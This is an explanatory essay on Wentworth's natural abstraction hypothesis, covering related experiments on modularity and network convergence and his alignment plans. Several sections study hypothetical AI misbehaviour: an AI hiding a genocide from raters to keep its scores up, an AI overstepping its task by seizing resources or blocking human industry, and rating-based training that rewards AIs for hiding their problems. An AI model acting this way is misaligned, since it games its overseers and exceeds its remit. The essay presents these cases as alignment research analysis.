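Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes several of the assumptions and explicitly presents the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. The agent can act randomly, it only needs to do well on average over a set of tests, and it may see only part of its environment. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the earlier theorem in a similar direction.)

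Nayebi also uses bets. Suppose an event has probability 1/2 + *m* and the agent bets on the wrong side with probability *w*. Its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance of winning, is

*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

For an event with probability 0.8, the regret is 0.75*w*, where *w* is how often the agent chooses the wrong side. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 0.03 can therefore choose the wrong side only 4% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, the regret is about 0.04*w*, so there is hardly any pressure to choose the right side.

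When the agent sees only part of the environment, it needs a memory to bet well. For example, a robot might reach a junction that looks the same whichever way it came, although the exit is probably on the left if it passed a red door and probably on the right if it passed a green one. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it has to bet the same way in both cases, and it will often be wrong in at least one. Nayebi uses this to derive a lower bound on regret. However, a yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent's probability is above or below 1/2. Recovering the probability itself takes a series of bets against lotteries with different known odds.

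One corollary comes close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If two agents both approach zero regret on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories must match up to an invertible recoding, so each agent's memory state determines the other's. But the corollary assumes the shared tests and the absence of extra distinctions, whereas the hypothesis needs the world to supply something like them. The encryption problem also remains, because encryption is an invertible recoding. Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

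### The search for modules

Wentworth hoped selection theorems would explain modularity, the division of a system into fairly separate parts. A body, for instance, has a heart and a liver rather than one organ that does both jobs. In 2022 he mentored a project on modularity at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq published the work as a series of posts, *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, and continued it after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

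They began with a leading explanation of modularity from biology, that environments which change one part at a time favour modular organisms. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, had reported such an effect in tiny simulated networks. The networks took as input a grid four pixels wide and two high, and had to detect patterns on its left and right sides. Evolution produced networks without clear modules when the task was always to report whether both patterns were present. When the task kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", it produced networks with one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs.

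McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq couldn't reproduce this. Their networks weren't modular under either regime, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. They hadn't copied every detail of the original, but they thought a general effect should survive small changes in the set-up. They suggested that switching repeatedly between two tasks might select for networks finely tuned to that one switch, which wouldn't need modules. A fairer test would keep the sub-tasks fixed and never repeat an overall task.

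A reader tried something similar with pairs of handwritten digits. One group of networks learned to add the two digits, and another learned weighted sums of them, with the weighting changing during training. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the activity inside the network changed, since it should change less in a modular network. The change averaged 0.68 for the fixed task and 0.55 for the varying one, over about four runs of each. This suggests that varying the task had some effect, though the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure.

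Measuring modularity was a problem throughout the project. The usual score comes from graph theory and compares the number of connections inside groups of neurons with the number expected by chance. It can count two connections that cancel each other out as heavy communication. Different versions of the score also gave conflicting results on whether the same network was modular. Wentworth had cited Filan's earlier finding of modularity in neural networks during the interview, but Filan later told the team that the result had disappeared under a different measure. Wentworth had also warned on AXRP that researchers lacked the right concept of modularity, and that theorems about the wrong one would need a lot of assumptions to prove very little. In line with that warning, the project produced some preliminary evidence that modular solutions are broader, but no general theorem about when modules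 appear.

Bushnaq has continued to work on how networks divide into parts. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues give a heuristic argument that modular networks can change their parameters in more ways without changing their behaviour, which would make them easier for training to find. The practical method that followed was much less useful on language models than on small networks.

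Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had more success with a different method. They split the 67 million parameters of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any given input. Switching off any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, should barely change the output. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions, such as helping to close brackets, and the researchers could edit the model's predictions about emotions by hand. They assumed that networks are modular to some degree, so their success is evidence that this model has separable parts, but it doesn't explain why training produced them.

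### Whether different networks converge

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to compare networks that different people trained in different ways. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The individual numbers mean different things in different networks, so researchers usually compare which inputs have similar embeddings in each network.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each image's ten nearest neighbours according to each network and counted how many were on both lists. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using about a thousand images from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models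 agreed more with the vision models, although the language models were trained only on text. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, far above the 0.01 expected by chance but well below a perfect score of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Some of the apparent trend came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: An Aristotelian View*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores even when the networks are no more alike. They corrected for this by comparing the scores with those they got after shuffling the inputs, so that the two networks' embeddings of the same image were no longer paired. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still converged on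 which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates between the embeddings of two text models without being shown the same text in both. The system maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space. It learns to produce translations that look like the other model's real embeddings, and to recover the original embedding by translating it back. For the best pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The system could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

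This is the best evidence so far against the encryption worry, at least for text models. If each model stored meanings in its own arbitrary code, a translator with no matching examples would have nothing to learn from. Nayebi's theorem guarantees only that some translation exists, but Jha and colleagues found one that a computer can learn.

These experiments don't show that the world itself causes the convergence. The networks all learned from photographs, text and code that people made, at a human scale and about things that interest people, and most of them have similar designs. Even a language model trained without images learns from descriptions written by people who can see. Sceptics argue that these shared influences are enough to explain the results, and that networks trained on data from other scales or instruments would learn different concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis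 also predicts convergence on human-made data, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would be to train networks on measurements that people hadn't selected or labelled, and check whether the networks still learned recognisable human concepts.

### The complaint about missing tests

In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that the programme had produced no major empirical tests. Nearly two years had passed since Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, and testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They thought researchers studying the insides of neural networks were already making progress on whether networks converge, without help from the programme.

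Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he does experiments when they help him find the right theory. He already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but he couldn't tell whether experiments on the details he was still unsure of would measure the right thing. The difficulty of measuring modularity and the later corrections to the similarity scores suggest that his worry was reasonable, but it also meant that he didn't seriously test his own hypothesis.

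The complaint is now only partly fair, because other researchers have run large experiments on convergence. But they measured neighbours and distances between embeddings, and none of the three studies above checked whether the shared features have the mediation and redundancy that define a natural latent. In *The Plan*, Wentworth said he wants a study that trains several kinds of network on data from physical systems and looks for convergence in what they represent and how they represent it. He called this side of the work wide open, and said he understood it less well than the mathematics of physical systems. He still has no way to work out how a network stores the structure of its environment without already knowing that structure.

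## From shared concepts to a target for alignment

Wentworth wants to find the concepts inside an AI because he thinks human values depend on concepts like them. He gave the argument to AXRP in pieces, which fit together like this:

1. People care about high-level things such as trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields.
2. These things are part of people's own picture of the world. So the inputs to a person's values are variables in that person's world model, and not complete states of the world.
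3. An AI can therefore act on human values only if it can match those variables to something in its own world model.
4. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, many of the matching variables will already be there.

Filan raised a simpler view, in which human values are a function that takes in a whole world and returns a number for how good it is. Wentworth objected that the world was made of quantum fields long before anyone's model included them, so they can't be the inputs to human values. Filan said he would happily defer to an AI that had the same function as him and better probabilities. Wentworth replied that the AI doesn't have a whole world in its head either, only a model whose variables don't have to correspond to anything outside it. Expected utility theory doesn't provide that correspondence, but the natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect at least some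 of it.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth described the difficulty more fully in his 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*. Someone who plants a tree wants it to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. People also want strangers they will never meet to be happy. So their values concern the actual state of the world, including parts they will never observe. But trees and happy strangers are latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear, and some latent variables correspond to nothing real. For example, if someone values the happiness of ghosts, it's unclear what a helpful AI should do, because ghosts don't exist.

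The pointers problem is to work out which structures in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

One of his examples is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rate each one. One of these worlds has a genocide in an obscure country. Suppose people give a peaceful world 80 points out of 100, and the world with the genocide 0 if they notice it and 80 if they don't. If the pictures reveal the genocide 5% of the time, that world averages 76. The AI can get the average back to 80 either by preventing the genocide or by keeping it out of the news, and the ratings give it no reason to prefer prevention.

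Asking people to rate the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this. They would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their world model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Watching how people behave doesn't work either, because you can't tell from people's choices how much they care about a stranger those choices can't affect.

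An AI that uses the human's world model may make bad predictions, but the things people value may not be defined in a better model. Wentworth finds hope in concepts like "tree", which refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth. Studying one tree helps to predict others, and an alien with a very different mind could notice that. He later tried to make this precise with natural latents. They might allow an AI to find the trees that people care about, though they can't provide anything for the word "ghost" to refer to.

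### Why Wentworth rejects easier routes

Filan asked why people can't just tell an AI what they value. Wentworth answered that they don't know. When someone says their favourite food is kale salad, he suspects they are thinking about how it sounds rather than whether they enjoy eating it.

Filan then raised narrower tasks, where self-knowledge matters less. Wentworth thought an AI that only proves theorems would be fairly safe but couldn't do many interesting things. An AI materials scientist, which takes a description of a material and works out how to make it, would be more useful. It would probably be fine for easy requests, but for a material with very strange properties it might have to design biological systems or nanomachines, and then its users should start to worry.

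They would also leave most of their conditions unstated. They want a way to make the material, but they don't want the AI to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process, and they probably wouldn't think to say so. Wentworth thought the list of such conditions was endless.

A general instruction not to change the world much might cover most of the list. Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation measures an action's impact by how much it changes the ability of many different agents to achieve their goals. Wentworth expected this to more or less work and linked it directly to his own theory. Most of a large world is far away from any given agent, so agents with very different goals mostly care about the same information that travels far.

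Wentworth objected that a low-impact AI won't do the big things people want done. If the strange material takes enormous amounts of energy to make, the AI will make as little of it as it can. Filan suggested gradually raising the limit on impact until the AI made enough. Wentworth replied that people want the material so they can use it, and a new industry is itself a huge impact, so the AI would try to stop them from building one. This assumes the AI counts what people do with the material as part of its own impact. Designers could try to exclude that, but they would then have to specify which consequences belong to the AI and which to its users.

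For these reasons Wentworth aimed at ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that learns human values in full and acts on them. He told Filan he would also be glad to have corrigibility (an AI's willingness to be corrected and to help people without steering them), if it "is actually a thing". But he thought researchers who work on corrigibility can easily fool themselves into ignoring the hard parts, while ambitious value learning makes those parts obvious.

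By the end of 2022, Wentworth took corrigibility more seriously. He had thought of it as a loose collection of tricks, but an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, struck him. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that builds another AI, and knows it might make mistakes, would want the new one to accept correction. If many minds would face this situation, corrigibility might be a natural concept. A reader objected that the argument was circular, because AIs would build their successors this way only if the concept already came naturally to them. Wentworth remained unsure, but he stopped choosing the target in advance. He now thought researchers should first find out which candidates, such as human values, corrigibility or "do what I mean", an AI's own concepts can express, and then choose from those.

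### From alignment by default to retargeting the search

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary training would be enough to align an AI, based on a two-stage scenario.

In the first stage, developers train a network to predict large amounts of data. Good predictions don't guarantee usable concepts, since a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values without showing where they were. But real networks often represent a concept such as "tree" with a single neuron or a single direction in their activity. Wentworth thought there was a 70% chance that human values would have a similarly simple representation.

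In the second stage, developers train a system on human feedback and give it access to the first network. The feedback is only a rough proxy for what people value. Ideally, the system will use the first network's concept of human values as an easy way to score well. For this to work, the feedback has to be accurate enough to pick out human values, but too noisy for the system to learn the process that generated it. Wentworth wasn't sure that any feedback could meet both conditions, and gave this stage a 10–20% chance. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure. He halved that for the long run, because people would rely on the first aligned AI to align its successors without being able to tell whether it was aligned.

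He has since narrowed the claim about the first stage. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, which he later considered at least 85% likely. He is less sure that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. If it isn't, an AI could have good concepts of trees and people but no single concept that would serve as a target for alignment.

In 2021 Wentworth posted the first version of *The Plan*, which he has updated every year since. The plan was to sort out the confusion about agency and then do ambitious value learning. He gave it a better than 50% chance of working in time, although he expected very powerful AI in 10 to 15 years.

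*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) replaces ambitious value learning with a more flexible second step. Researchers would look through an AI's concepts for a good target and then "retarget the search". Wentworth suggests that a capable AI may contain a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to achieve whatever goal it is given. If so, researchers could set the chosen concept as its goal.

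They would first need a reliable translation between the AI's concepts and their own. Researchers often assume that each neuron, or each direction in a network's activity, stands for one concept, and then find that it stands for several unrelated ones. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers chose the units themselves instead of discovering which units the network uses. He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in brains and trained networks come to match the same structures in the environment. Such a theorem would provide the translation.

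The translation wouldn't have to be perfect. Let U(x) be how good option x really is and V(x) be how good it is according to the goal in the AI. Suppose V is never off by more than ε. If the AI picks the option x with the highest V, and x* is the option that is really best, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The danger is a goal that is nearly right in most cases and badly wrong in a few, because a powerful search for high V is likely to find those few. Wentworth's example is the Soviet factory that was judged on the number of nails it produced and turned out huge numbers of useless little ones.

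*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps this plan, but Wentworth's expectations about other researchers have changed a lot. In 2021 he thought alignment would become a field with shared questions and tools in about five years. In the 2022 interview, Filan put the figure at 5 to 10 years. Wentworth didn't dispute this and said he was trying to make it happen. For example, a clear definition of a good abstraction would let many people look for good abstractions independently and know when they had found one.

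At the end of 2022, Wentworth thought progress was slightly ahead of schedule and gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Two years later he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. They had spent three or four months on an image editor based on natural latents, which didn't work very well. It taught them so little that they called the project a major mistake. The longer end of Filan's range is still years away, but Wentworth no longer relies on the prediction.

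### Whether an AI would share the concepts that matter

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tried to identify the main difference between his views and those of Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to have concepts fundamentally alien to ours, "at least in the places which matter". When Wentworth changed that one assumption in his own thinking, he reached roughly Yudkowsky's conclusions.

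Yudkowsky confirmed only part of this. He worried that concepts such as corrigibility and human values might be unnatural for an AI. But he guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that current machine learning could robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intended, even if their intention translated fairly simply into the AI's concepts. If he is right, experiments on whether networks converge can't settle the dispute.

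A reader of the 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist, but made an exception for concepts that depend on the architecture of the mind that uses them. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. How people's values develop as they learn and reflect may also depend on how human minds work, so giving an AI today's concepts wouldn't make its values develop as ours would. The reader thought designers would have to specify human values indirectly, roughly as whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI probably wouldn't form that concept unless someone taught it, and the reader couldn't see how anyone would then point the AI's search at it.

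The point about love and humour seems weaker for an AI that learns from human writing. To predict the next line of a love letter or a joke, it needs some representation of love or humour, whatever its architecture. But a representation that works for ordinary letters and jokes might still be badly wrong in unusual cases, and a powerful search would tend to find those cases. The point about how values develop is harder to answer, because text mostly shows how people have changed their minds so far.

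Another reader replied that an AI with a humanlike architecture would be more likely to have human concepts, but that it would be no easier to make those concepts the AI's goal, and a good outcome requires doing so.

### Having a concept and being moved by it

Wentworth agrees that this is the weak step in alignment by default. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he repeated his 10% estimate and said he expects the part about shared concepts to work. The problem is giving a network rewards and hoping it picks up the right goal. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, and the best model of their ratings predicts the errors too. An AI that learns to maximise the ratings may therefore pursue what raters approve of, even if it has an accurate concept of what they want.

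Checking the results and trying again might not fix this. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagined developers trying many training objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to do roughly what people want. That process also favours AIs that only look good. He considered this the most likely way for the approach to fail, and it could happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. He later added that training on human ratings rewards a system for hiding its problems. Developers can't fix a problem they don't notice, and if they have missed it ten times, they will probably miss it the next ten times too.

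None of this counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis. An AI could share people's concepts and understand exactly what they want, yet have learned in training to pursue something else.

Retargeting is meant to avoid the problem with rewards, but it needs an AI whose goal people can replace. One critic of the 2025 update thought the idea made no sense for human values. People's values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships, and the critic expected an AI's values to be just as scattered. If a small edit to someone's brain were meant to make them spend much of 50 years on a well-supplied desert island working on one particular problem in number theory, they would sooner or later ask themselves why they were doing it. An edit that stopped them from asking would probably ruin their mathematics too, because solving a hard problem requires constantly asking which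 questions are worth pursuing.

Another reader answered that people can easily plan for goals completely different from their own, and that these plans are about as good as their usual ones. General problem-solvers also split big problems into smaller ones, so their search has to accept new targets all the time. The critic agreed that this might work for ten minutes but doubted that it would last for years. After a few hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems. Human values still looked much harder to the critic, because the edit would have to survive everything the AI later learned and all the ways it changed.

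Wentworth assumes that a general-purpose search exists, but he accepts that this could turn out to be false. Even if it is, he expects that a reliable way to read an AI's concepts would remove the main obstacle to understanding what goes on inside it.
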